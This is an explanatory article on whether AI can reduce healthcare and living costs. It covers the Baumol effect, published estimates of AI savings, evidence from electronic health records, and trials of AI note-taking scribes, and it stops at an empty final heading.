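# Can AI lower the cost of living and healthcare?

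## Why have healthcare and other services become more expensive while many goods became cheaper?

The cost of living is what a household has to spend to maintain its way of life, including housing, food, transport, insurance, medical care and schooling. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many goods have become cheaper relative to everything else, while most services that depend on people's time have become more expensive. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the paid work in those services, such as drafting a doctor's notes or processing an insurance claim. A service that takes fewer hours of work could cost less to provide, and the people who pay for it could then pay less. Neither result is guaranteed, and both depend a good deal on why services became more expensive.

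### What households and countries spend

The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), an official survey. Its largest items, with healthcare and education, were these:

| Category | Spending in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $27,790 | 33.9% |
| Transportation | $13,492 | 16.5% |
| Food | $10,633 | 13.0% |
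| Personal insurance and pensions | $10,175 | 12.4% |
| Healthcare | $6,470 | 7.9% |
| Education | $1,583 | 1.9% |

Healthcare spending looks modest here, at less than half of what households spend on transport. Two-thirds of the $6,470 spent on healthcare went to health insurance, and only $1,260 went to medical services and $672 to drugs.

However, governments and businesses pay most of the country's medical bill. In its *NHE Fact Sheet*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public insurance for older and poorer Americans, puts total health spending in 2024 at $5.3 trillion. That is $15,474 per person, or 18.0% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. It is also about $39,000 for each of the 135.8 million households in the spending survey, while the average household reported spending $6,197 that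 year. By CMS's accounting, federal, state and local governments paid 47% of the total, households 28% and private businesses 18%. Families pay much of the government and business shares indirectly, through taxes and through pay that goes to an insurer instead of to them. A fall in the cost of care could therefore reach a family as lower taxes or higher wages, even if its own medical bills stayed the same.

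US health spending has been growing as a share of GDP for a long time. It was 5% of GDP in 1960, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). The latest official projections, summarised in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, are 18.4% for 2025 and 20.6% for 2034.

No other rich country spends as much on healthcare as the United States. *Health expenditure in relation to GDP*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses slightly different definitions and reports US spending of 17.2% of GDP in 2024, followed by Germany at 12.3%. The average across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was 9.3%. Spending per person, adjusted for price differences between countries, was $14,885 in the United States and $6,747 in the United Kingdom. Health spending has also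 grown as a share of GDP elsewhere, rising almost continuously across the OECD through the 1990s and 2000s. In Britain, where the government finances 81% of healthcare, the Office for National Statistics estimates that the share reached 11.4% in 2025, compared with 10% or less throughout the decade before the pandemic.

### Prices and spending are different things

All the figures above are for spending, which is price multiplied by quantity. Price is what a buyer pays for one unit, such as a visit, a scan or a year of tuition. US health spending grew 7.3% in 2025, but CRFB notes that health prices rose only 2.6%, the same as consumer prices in general. The rest of the growth, about 4.5%, came from people using more care or more intensive treatment. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS's actuaries gave a similar explanation for 2024. The actuaries expect health prices to outpace general inflation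 again later in the decade, but for now lower prices would address the smaller part of the growth in spending.

Over longer periods, rising prices account for more of the growth in spending. Since 2000, medical care prices have grown 33% more than consumer prices overall, according to *How Does Medical Inflation Compare to Inflation* from KFF, a health policy organisation. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) tracks inflation-adjusted US prices from 1950 to 2016. Higher education cost nearly six times as much in 2016 as in 1950, and healthcare and professional services such as law and accounting cost more than three times as much. Home appliances fell to about a seventh of their 1950 price. A new vehicle cost half as much as in 1950, while car repairs cost 75% more. The gap has kept widening. College tuition has more than tripled since 1997, while the price of televisions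 has fallen 98%, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*.

### The Baumol effect

Making a car and repairing one use similar materials and skills, but productivity has grown at different rates in the two kinds of work. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. Unit cost is what the provider spends to produce one visit, lesson, lamp or home. If labour were the only input, unit cost would be the wage divided by productivity, as *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* (Vincent, 2026) explains. For example, if a worker earns $30 an hour and makes ten units an hour, the labour cost of each unit is $3.

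In a hypothetical economy, workers can choose between jobs in lamp factories and doctors' surgeries. Both initially pay $20 an hour, and an hour of work produces two lamps or two consultations. Over thirty years, better machines double the factories' output. Competition for workers also doubles the factory wage, and the surgeries have to match it or lose their staff.

| | At the start | Thirty years later |
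|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage in both sectors | $20 | $40 |
| Lamps per hour | 2 | 4 |
| Labour cost of a lamp | $10 | $10 |
| Consultations per hour | 2 | 2 |
| Labour cost of a consultation | $10 | $20 |

Under the Baumol effect, services whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive because their wages must keep up with those in sectors where productivity grows faster. A medical consultation can therefore double in price relative to a lamp without doctors becoming lazier or greedier. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the effect in the 1960s, in a study of the performing arts. Helland and Tabarrok use the example of a Beethoven quartet, which took four players 40 minutes to perform in both 1826 and 2010. After adjusting for inflation, the labour in one performance, valued at the average production wage, was worth about $3 in 1826 and $70 in 2010,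 a 23-fold rise.

A service's unit cost rises whenever its productivity grows more slowly than wages, even if that productivity is improving. If wages grow at a yearly rate *w* and the service's productivity at a rate *s*, after *t* years its unit cost has changed by the factor ((1 + *w*) / (1 + *s*))^*t*. With wages growing 2% a year and productivity 0.5%, the unit cost is 56% higher after thirty years. Reducing that increase requires a higher *s*, which AI used within the service might bring, whereas AI that speeds up only factories would raise *w* and make the service more expensive relative to goods.

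In this example, a consultation costs half an hour's wages at both the start and the end, so society can afford as many consultations as before, and more lamps. Helland and Tabarrok emphasize this point and object to the older name "cost disease". But consultations remain as affordable only for people whose pay has kept up. By Helland and Tabarrok's own figures, the real incomes of US physicians tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers hardly changed, so seeing a doctor has become less affordable for a bus driver.

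That same contrast is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, which assumes everyone earns the same wage. Vincent concedes that a nurse cannot become a software engineer overnight, and that wages even out across sectors slowly, if at all. Helland and Tabarrok argue that the relevant wage is the one for skilled labour, which has become more valuable across the economy. Healthcare and education use a lot of skilled labour, and the amount they use per patient or pupil has not fallen much.

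Price indexes also poorly capture how much healthcare improved between 1960 and 2016, as treatments got better and people lived longer. Some of the apparent stagnation in healthcare productivity is probably improvement that these indexes miss, though Helland and Tabarrok doubt that any correction would bring healthcare's productivity growth close to manufacturing's.

### Rival explanations

The main alternative explanation is government policy. On this account, public insurance, insurance mandates and student loans raise demand for care and education, while licensing rules and required staff ratios stop supply from growing to meet it, so the extra money raises prices. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, summarises this as subsidising demand and restricting supply. Other critics stress the cost of complying with regulation, or the market power of large hospital groups.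 All of these explanations are compatible with the Baumol effect, but economists dispute how much each contributes.

Helland and Tabarrok tested several explanations for price increases using data on 139 US industries between 1987 and 2016. They compared price changes with changes in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, not just labour. Prices rose most where productivity grew least, especially in industries with highly educated workers. Growth in regulation had no clear relation to prices. Growth in market concentration, measured by the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales, had a weak relation to prices that disappeared when they excluded tobacco and petroleum products.

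This is good evidence for the Baumol effect, but weaker evidence against rival explanations than it looks. The regulation index is based on the text of federal rules, while states and localities do much of the licensing of doctors, set staff ratios for nurseries and decide what can be built where. Some of the link between productivity and prices may also be a measurement artefact. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index, so if the index overstates price growth, measured productivity growth will be too low by the same amount.

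The national share of the largest hospital chains is also a poor measure of concentration, because patients choose among the hospitals in one city. One or two health systems control at least 75% of inpatient care in 83% of US metropolitan areas, according to KFF's *Hospital Prices Have Risen Much Faster for Private Insurance Than Medicare*. Since 2019, the prices that private insurers negotiate have risen much faster than those that Medicare pays. Nurses' wages alone cannot explain the gap, because the same nurses look after both groups of patients. However, KFF acknowledges that higher labour and supply costs during the pandemic pushed hospitals to bargain harder.

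Market power explains the long trend poorly. Real health spending per person grew 6.2% a year in the 1960s and less than 2% a year in the period before Helland and Tabarrok wrote. If hospital mergers were the main cause of rising spending, growth should have sped up as markets consolidated.

An office-based physician in the United States needs 2.2 administrative workers, about twice as many as in Canada. This helps to explain why American care is expensive, but does little to explain why it keeps getting more expensive. If paperwork took a tenth of health spending in 1950, when spending was roughly $1,000 per person in today's money, and all other costs then doubled, paperwork would have to account for the rest of the rise to $10,000. It would now take up 82% of all spending, which is not plausible. Malpractice payments explain even less, since they are only about 0.12% of health spending.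 Cutting administrative work would still save a lot of money, but it would lower costs once without slowing their growth.

The argument over subsidies is harder to settle. Helland and Tabarrok point out that Americans have bought more care and schooling as prices rose. The number of physicians per person, for example, has more than doubled since 1960. If prices had gone up only because of waste or red tape, buyers should have cut back. This reasoning counts against a pure cost explanation but not against subsidies, which would also raise price and quantity together by increasing demand. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts the Baumol effect but argues that government spending greatly amplified it by raising the demand for doctors and teachers, and with it their pay. In a further reply, he fairly objects that the 139-industry study tested the effect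 of regulation but did not test whether prices rose faster where governments pay a larger share.

Cosmetic surgery hints at what such a test might find, because it needs surgeons and nurses like any other surgery but patients mostly pay for it themselves. According to a post on Econlib, its price rose 32%, far less than medical costs overall, while consumer prices rose 47%. If scarce skilled labour fully explained rising medical costs, cosmetic surgery should also have become more expensive relative to consumer prices. But one specialty is weak evidence, and cosmetic surgery may differ from the rest of medicine in other ways, such as how easily surgeons can standardise the work.

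Comparisons between countries weaken the case for blaming American policy. Vincent reports that Jochen Hartwig tested Baumol's model on health spending in 19 OECD countries from 1970 to 2002 and found support for it, even though their insurance systems were very different. Kling grants that similar growth everywhere is a problem for those who blame American policy. But he replies that patients pay little out of pocket in most rich countries, so their policies may not differ in the way that matters.

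The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9. People who blame limits on supply see this as a shortage that keeps doctors' pay high. Helland and Tabarrok instead take it as a sign that the country devotes fewer real resources to care than its spending suggests, and they argue that doctors there earn more because all highly skilled Americans do.

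Rising health spending may also reflect a rational choice. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that as people grow richer, it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their income on living longer. This could explain why people buy more care, but not why prices rise. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo also found that when oil booms raised incomes in parts of the United States, health spending rose by a smaller percentage than income, which counts against Hall and Jones's explanation.

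Helland and Tabarrok also recognize causes other than the Baumol effect. Subway lines in New York and Los Angeles cost two to ten times as much to build as those in cities of other developed countries, which they attribute to union contracts and a legal system that gives many parties a veto. The price of a house also includes the price of land, and builders can't make land more plentiful by becoming more productive.

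The Baumol effect looks like the best single explanation for why labour-heavy services have grown steadily more expensive over many decades and in many countries. Other explanations better account for why American care is so expensive to begin with, and for prices in particular markets such as hospital care for the privately insured. An AI tool that raises output per hour of work addresses the cause when slow productivity growth keeps a price rising. But if the price reflects bargaining power or scarce land, the same tool may reduce the provider's costs without lowering the buyer's price.

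### From time saved to a lower bill

Households therefore notice a saving only if the time saved on a task lowers the unit cost of the service, the lower cost leads to a lower price, and the lower price leads to lower spending.

Suppose a medical visit costs $200 to provide, and $100 of that pays for the clinician's time. If the clinician spends a fifth of that time writing notes, the notes cost $20 per visit. A software tool that cuts note-writing time by 10% would save $2, or 1% of the cost of the visit.

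That is the gross saving. The net saving subtracts the cost of buying, installing and supervising the tool, and if that cost exceeds $2 a visit, the visit becomes more expensive to provide. In *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* (2026), Caroline Pearson, whose organisation PHTI assesses digital health products, gives the example of a tool that saves a health system $10 million in labour but sells for $12 million.

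Even the gross $2 is not an actual saving at first. The time saved is a tenth of a fifth, or 2%, of the clinician's time, which is a little under ten minutes in an eight-hour day of visits. A salaried clinician earns the same whether or not those minutes are spent on notes. The clinic gains financially only if it fits in more patients or pays for fewer hours. Otherwise the clinician goes home slightly earlier, which may be valuable but does not lower the cost of a visit.

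How far the buyer's price falls depends on pass-through, the share of a change in the provider's cost that reaches that price. If the clinic had been charging exactly its cost of $200, full pass-through would lower the price to $198, and a pass-through of one half would lower it to $199. In healthcare the buyer is usually a private or public insurer, which uses premiums or taxes to pay providers on the patient's behalf. It pays either a set amount for each visit, test or procedure (fee for service) or a fixed amount per patient per period, whatever care the patient receives (capitation). Neither amount falls automatically when the work becomes quicker, so the provider keeps the $2 until someone lowers the rate.

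A lower price need not mean lower total spending. At $200 each, a thousand visits cost $200,000. If the price falls to $198, eleven extra visits would push the total back above $200,000. The extra visits may benefit patients, but they would leave no savings for the people who pay the premiums or taxes.

Automating a task can't save more than the task costs. A tool that wrote every note with no help from the clinician would save at most $20 of the $200. To save more, it would have to reduce the other $180 by doing some of the clinician's work with the patient or some of the work around the visit.

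## How much could AI save in healthcare, according to the estimates?

The most quoted estimate comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2023). It estimated that wider use of AI could cut US health spending by 5 to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The country spent $15,474 per person on healthcare in 2024, so a 5 to 10% cut would save about $770 to $1,550 per person. That would offset only about a year's growth in spending, which rose 7.3% in 2025.

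### Where the US figure comes from

Sahni and colleagues split the 2019 costs of hospitals, doctors' practices and private insurers into administrative work and medical care. They then listed uses for AI in each kind of organisation, grouped them, and assigned each group a percentage saving. Hospitals, for example, had costs of $1,096 billion, of which $508 billion went on clinical staff. One group of uses covers quality and safety, such as software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. They put the saving from this group at 2 to 4%, or $15 billion to $25 billion a year. These ranges don't quite match, because 2 to 4% of $508 billion is $10 billion to $20 billion, though some of the saving may fall elsewhere in hospitals' budgets.

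Adding up all the groups gives these totals:

| | Costs in 2019 | Net saving per year | Administrative share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $1,135 billion | $80–110 billion | 20% |
| Hospitals | $1,096 billion | $60–120 billion | 40% |
| Doctors' practices | $711 billion | $20–60 billion | 50% |
| Public insurers | $511 billion | $30–40 billion | 20% |
| Other providers, such as dentists | $817 billion | $10–30 billion | 50% |

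The figures for public insurers and other providers, about a fifth of the total saving, are extrapolations. They are based on the assumption that public insurers could save at three-quarters of the rate of private insurers, and other providers at half the rate of doctors' practices.

Administration would account for $65 billion to $135 billion of the savings, about 35% of the total. Most of the savings would come from medical care, through changes such as fuller operating-room schedules and fewer avoidable readmissions. So far, though, AI has spread fastest in billing and claims management. PHTI says this is because administrative tools are unregulated and make money for the organisations that adopt them, while payment systems have no good way to pay for clinical work done by software (reported in Owens, 2026, *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*).

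The table also counts some money twice, because 85% of private insurers' costs are payments for medical care, which reappear as revenue for hospitals and doctors. Its costs add up to $4.27 trillion, although the US spent only about $3.8 trillion on healthcare in 2019. If AI prevents a readmission, the hospital avoids the cost of treating the patient and the insurer avoids the bill. The total could include both savings, and Sahni and colleagues describe no adjustment for that.

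They call the total a reduction in health spending, but for hospitals and doctors they calculated a reduction in the providers' costs. Spending would fall by the same amount only if providers passed all of their savings on to insurers and patients. One of their case studies shows why that is doubtful. A regional hospital was losing surgery to its competitors. Its operating rooms looked fully booked, but surgeons used only about 60% of the time, and AI scheduling increased the open time by 30%. That made the hospital more productive, but a hospital that wants to win back surgery will fill the open time with more operations, and insurers will pay for each one.

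The estimate is for full adoption. The authors thought that health organisations could achieve the savings within five years, by about 2028, using technology that already existed. In their experience, fewer than 10% of them had fully integrated AI into their work. The estimate subtracts the yearly cost of running the tools but not the initial cost of building them. The authors put that initial cost at 1 to 1.5 times the annual saving, or $200 billion to $540 billion for the whole country. Replacing core computer systems, or getting staff to change how they work, would cost extra.

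The savings percentages come mostly from the authors' own experience. Three of the four worked at the consultancy McKinsey, and the fourth, David Cutler, is an economist at Harvard. They acknowledge this, and also that few experiments had measured AI's effect on costs.

The 5 to 10% estimate is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers questions. Generative AI can now do clerical and clinical work that nobody could automate in 2023. The estimate is best treated as a rough guess at what AI could save if everyone adopted the older tools and those tools worked as well as the consultants expected. It gives little idea of what will happen by 2028.

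Other forecasts vary even more. The consultancy Oliver Wyman projects savings of 4% to 22% of health costs by 2040, according to Insurance Business' *AI could erase up to 60% of looming healthcare cost surge*. MedTech Europe's *AI can have a significant socio-economic impact on European health systems* (2020), an infographic from the medical technology industry's trade association, puts the potential saving in Europe at €200 billion a year, or 12% of health spending. That total includes "opportunity costs", meaning the value of time that staff could spend on something else, but freeing up that time doesn't by itself lower anyone's bill. The infographic also equates 1.8 billion freed hours with 500,000 full-time staff, which implies that each would work almost 70 hours a week.

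In September 2026, Sahni, with other co-authors, proposed ways in the medical journal *JAMA* to keep US health spending below 20% of GDP in 2034. That would mean cutting $242 billion from that year's spending, which CRFB says is officially projected to be $9.0 trillion. AI provides over 60% of the plan's maximum savings, according to *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes about employers' health insurance, objects that providers are currently using AI to justify higher bills, and that administrative savings may never reach the people who buy insurance.

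### A much smaller estimate for Britain and Australia

*Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care* (Sarkar, Drovandi and Reddy, 2026) estimates that AI could save about $949 million a year in the United Kingdom and $737 million in Australia. The savings would be 0.26% of the UK's total health spending of £292 billion (about $371 billion) and 0.43% of Australia's A$252.5 billion (about $172 billion).

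The study covers radiology, workflow (administrative and clinical processes) and workforce (mainly staff scheduling). For each area, the authors calculated the saving as a product:

saving = *B* × *w* × *A* × *E* × (1 − *R*)

Here *B* is total health spending, *w* is the area's share of it, *A* is the proportion of the work that uses AI, *E* is the fraction by which AI cuts costs where it succeeds, and *R* is the probability that a deployment fails to deliver its savings. The UK spends about $3.05 billion on radiology. With the study's central values of 17% for *A*, 43% for *E* and 35.5% for *R*, the saving is about $144 million.

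Nobody knows *A*, *E* and *R* exactly, so the paper uses a Bayesian method. It starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, based on earlier studies, then revises it to fit further data. For UK radiology, the initial estimate of the average risk of failure was 57%. But when the National Health Service (NHS) funded 66 of its hospital organisations to use AI for chest scans, 23 had not got it into clinical use by the time researchers reported on the programme. This 35% failure rate lowered the estimate to 35.5%. A computer simulation tried many combinations of values and gave more weight to those that fitted the data, which produced a range of savings as well as an average.

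If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the UK would save between $721 million and $1.174 billion, and Australia between $526 million and $954 million. Changing the assumptions about adoption, effectiveness and failure widens the ranges to $357 million to $1.85 billion for the UK, and $267 million to $1.45 billion for Australia. Even the highest estimates are only 0.5% of UK health spending and 0.85% of Australia's.

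The 95% ranges look more precise than they are. In each area, the authors estimated three unknowns from only one or two savings figures, which they had constructed from published studies. The model mostly puts a range around those figures. For the UK workforce, its input was about $581 million and its output was $592 million. For Australian radiology, both were about $80 million. Some of the published evidence is also thin. The workflow figure, which is supposed to represent administration in general, comes from a single radiotherapy trial.

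All these savings are gross, because Sarkar and colleagues did not subtract the cost of licences, integration, training, cybersecurity or any extra biopsies that AI screening might lead to. Workforce savings make up 62% of the UK total and 76% of the Australian total, and Sarkar and colleagues advise treating them mainly as freed staff time, not cash. Without them, the gross saving in each country is about 0.1% of health spending.

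Most of the gap between these results and the American ones comes from adoption. In the central estimate for the UK workforce, for example, AI affects only 3.9% of the work. If AI reached all the work in all three areas and never failed, the same formula would give a UK saving of about $35 billion, or 9% of health spending, which is close to the top of the NBER range. That figure isn't a credible forecast, because most of it comes from applying a percentage saving on overtime and scheduling to the entire pay bill, but it shows how much a savings estimate depends on the assumed level of adoption.

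### What evaluations of individual tools found

Economic evaluations compare the costs and health effects of a particular tool with those of usual care. Van Kessel (2026), in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, searched about 18,000 records for the London School of Economics and found 98 such evaluations, 51 of them of high quality. AI was clearly preferable in 36% of all evaluations and 44% of the high-quality ones. This roughly means that the tool did better on cost or health without doing worse on the other. The rest aren't all failures, since they can include tools that improve health at extra cost.

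Van Kessel sees potential in these results but concludes that they can't yet support claims of savings in the hundreds of billions. An evaluation of one tool doesn't show how many hospitals will use it, or whether using it will shrink their budgets. The evaluations also most often concerned eye care and cancer, while Sahni and colleagues, in the NBER estimate, expected much of the saving to come from hospital operations and from insurers' management of claims and care.

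Many evaluations also leave out part of the cost. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of 117 studies, found that most reported cost savings or good value for money. But only 28% of the studies counted the cost of implementing the tool, and 57% counted the cost of running it. Most of the tools were at an early stage of development, with little testing in ordinary practice.

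Data from real patients can also be hard to interpret. After one hospital introduced an AI model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its average cost per sepsis admission fell 7.1%, from €26,517 to €24,630. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* puts the reduction at 26% to 31% after statistical adjustment. But costs were already falling by €129 a quarter before the hospital introduced the model, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

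### Good value for money can still mean higher spending

A treatment is cost-effective if the extra health it brings is worth the extra money. Economists divide the difference in cost between the treatment and usual care by the difference in health, which they usually measure in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

Suppose an AI screening programme costs $500,000, avoids $200,000 of later treatment and adds 10 QALYs. Its net cost is $300,000, or $30,000 per QALY. Most American health economists would consider that good value, but insurers would still pay $300,000 more than before. Existing cancer screening works the same way. *The AI healthcare paradox* (2026), by the insurance broker and consultancy WTW, points out that every recommended cancer screening costs less than $100,000 per QALY, yet none saves money overall.

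AI could also raise spending by recommending more care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) compares doctors with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write and answer questions. Across 200 cases, the models' recommended tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices. The extra tests might be cost-effective if they caught enough serious illness, but they would still raise spending.

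### The forecasts for electronic health records

Researchers made similar forecasts when American hospitals were about to move from paper to electronic records. In 2005, Richard Hillestad and colleagues at the RAND Corporation predicted in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that the new systems could eventually save more than $81 billion a year, about 4% of US health spending at the time. Most of this would come from greater efficiency, such as shorter hospital stays and nurses spending less time on paperwork. That same year, Jan Walker and colleagues forecast in *The Value of Health Care Information Exchange and Interoperability* that exchanging records electronically would save $77.8 billion a year.

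Like the NBER figure, the RAND figure measured potential savings. It assumed that 90% of providers would adopt the systems and change how they worked to take advantage of them. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, criticised this and objected that the RAND team had left out studies that found no benefits. Companies that sold record systems, including Cerner and General Electric, had helped pay for RAND's research.

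In 2009 Congress provided tens of billions of dollars to help hospitals and doctors buy the systems. The share of hospitals with at least a basic one rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, but the predicted savings did not appear. In 2013 two RAND researchers, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, reviewed the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology*. Annual health spending had grown by $800 billion, and the evidence on efficiency was mixed. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise their work. Fee-for-service payment gave providers little reason to reorganise, since a hospital that avoids a duplicate scan loses the payment for it.

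Spending might have risen faster without electronic records, so its rise doesn't prove that they saved nothing. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (David Dranove and colleagues, 2014) provides a better test by tracking costs at thousands of US hospitals from 1996 to 2009. On average, costs rose slightly after a hospital adopted electronic records. Where conditions were favourable, such as where workers with computing skills were easy to find, costs fell after three years. Elsewhere, they were still higher after six years. If AI follows the same pattern, savings will arrive late and only at some of the country's 6,000 hospitals, whereas the NBER estimate applies the same percentages to all of them.

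## Do AI note-taking tools save doctors' time?

Electronic records did not bring the savings that RAND forecast, and they gave doctors more to type. American doctors now spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. In controlled studies, these tools have saved doctors between almost nothing and about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day of appointments, and doctors have used only part of that time to see more patients.

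### How an ambient scribe works

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes how doctors usually use these tools. The doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts recording on a phone. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The draft appears in the patient's electronic record soon after the recording ends. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs it.

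An AI note-taking tool saves doctors the time it takes to write a note, minus the time it takes to check the draft. Doctors have to check drafts because these sometimes leave out information or attribute a remark to the wrong person.

Before AI note-taking tools, about 15% of outpatient doctors at UCSF used a human scribe, who sat in the room or listened remotely. The rest typed their notes, often with templates and text copied from earlier visits. Human scribes cost too much for most practices.

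By early 2025, about 60 companies were selling ambient scribes in the United States. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), could not recall another technology that had spread so fast through American healthcare without a legal mandate. Hospitals bought the scribes mainly to reduce burnout, which 48% of doctors reported in 2023, and in many places doctors asked for them. The tools also worked with existing record systems, needed little training, and threatened few jobs because few hospitals employed many human scribes. Saving money was a secondary aim, and one hospital executive told PHTI that they would work out the financial return later.

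### What controlled studies found

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use an AI scribe called Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or write notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Given the margins of error, the true saving could be as low as 1.8% for Nabla or as high as 9.4% for DAX, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better.

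UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the tool itself saved about 23 seconds per note.

Doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it saved roughly 78 seconds in each one. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reported a similar saving of 72.6 seconds per patient, but it compared visits with and without a scribe and did not assign the tool at random.

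*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a larger effect at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 participants eventually got the AI scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (a stepped-wedge design). Clinicians with the scribe spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, and the result barely changed when the researchers removed the most extreme measurements. The participants had agreed in advance to use the scribe, and they typically used it for 71% of their notes, about twice the rate at UCLA. That probably explains much of the difference between the trials.

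The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025. It compared how much documentation time, visits and revenue changed for the 1,809 who received an AI scribe and the 6,772 who did not, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. The scribe reduced documentation time by 16 minutes, or 10%, for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Users also averaged about half an extra visit a week and $167 more revenue a month.

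Most of these clinicians chose to have a scribe, and enthusiasts may have changed their habits in other ways at the same time, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But the averages also include many people who hardly used the tool. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes and had one extra visit a week, but they made up only 32% of users.

All three studies tested products from 2025 or earlier. If newer scribes make fewer mistakes, doctors will spend less time correcting notes, and the time savings could be larger.

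### Why Kaiser Permanente's figure is so small

Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats patients, offered an AI scribe to its doctors in Northern California in late 2023. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (Feldheim, 2025) reports that users saved an estimated 15,791 hours over 63 weeks compared with non-users. Across 7,260 doctors, that averages a little over two hours each, or about two minutes a week.

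The main reason is that most of the doctors rarely used the tool. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* reports 2,576,627 visits with a scribe, about 355 per doctor, or fewer than six a week. Fewer than half of the doctors used it 100 times or more. The top third of users accounted for 89% of all use, and Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that these frequent users saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others.

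Dividing the hours by the visits gives a saving of 22 seconds per visit. At 20 visits a day, 220 days a year, a doctor would save about 27 hours a year. The table compares the studies on the same basis, assuming 20 visits in an eight-hour day for the Wisconsin and five-centre studies.

| Study | Reported saving | Approximate saving per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues (Nabla) | 9.5% of time per note | 23 seconds |
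| Afshar and Baumann | 0.36 hours a day | 65 seconds |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes per eight clinic hours | 48 seconds |
| Kaiser Permanente | 15,791 hours in 63 weeks | 22 seconds |

Kaiser's result is weaker than it looks in the table because it covers only visits where the doctor used the scribe, while the other rows are averages over all visits. Still, the saving in every study was around a minute per visit or less.

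Earlier claims were much bigger. The American Medical Association covered Kaiser's ten-week pilot under the headline *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that average time per note in that pilot fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. Users' time therefore fell by 12 seconds more per note than non-users' time.

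### How much of the time became extra visits

In the five-centre study, the 16 minutes saved were 3.3% of the eight scheduled hours. If clinicians had used all of that time for extra appointments of the usual length, their visits would have risen by about 3.3%. Visits actually rose by 1.7%, so roughly half of the saved time became extra visits. This estimate is loose because the margin of error on the number of visits allows anything from a fifth to almost nine-tenths, and some of the extra patients may have filled slots that would otherwise have stayed empty.

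The half-visit gain mostly reflects a smaller decline in visits among users, rather than busier clinics. Before any adjustment, users' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 over the study, while non-users' fell from 26.3 to 24.5.

Primary care clinicians saved the most time of the three specialty groups, about 27 minutes per eight hours, but had no clear increase in visits. Medical specialists saved less than half as much time, yet added about as many visits as the saved time allowed. None of the five centres required scribe users to see more patients, and most of the hospital leaders PHTI consulted said increasing visits was not a priority.

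### Does a scribe pay for itself?

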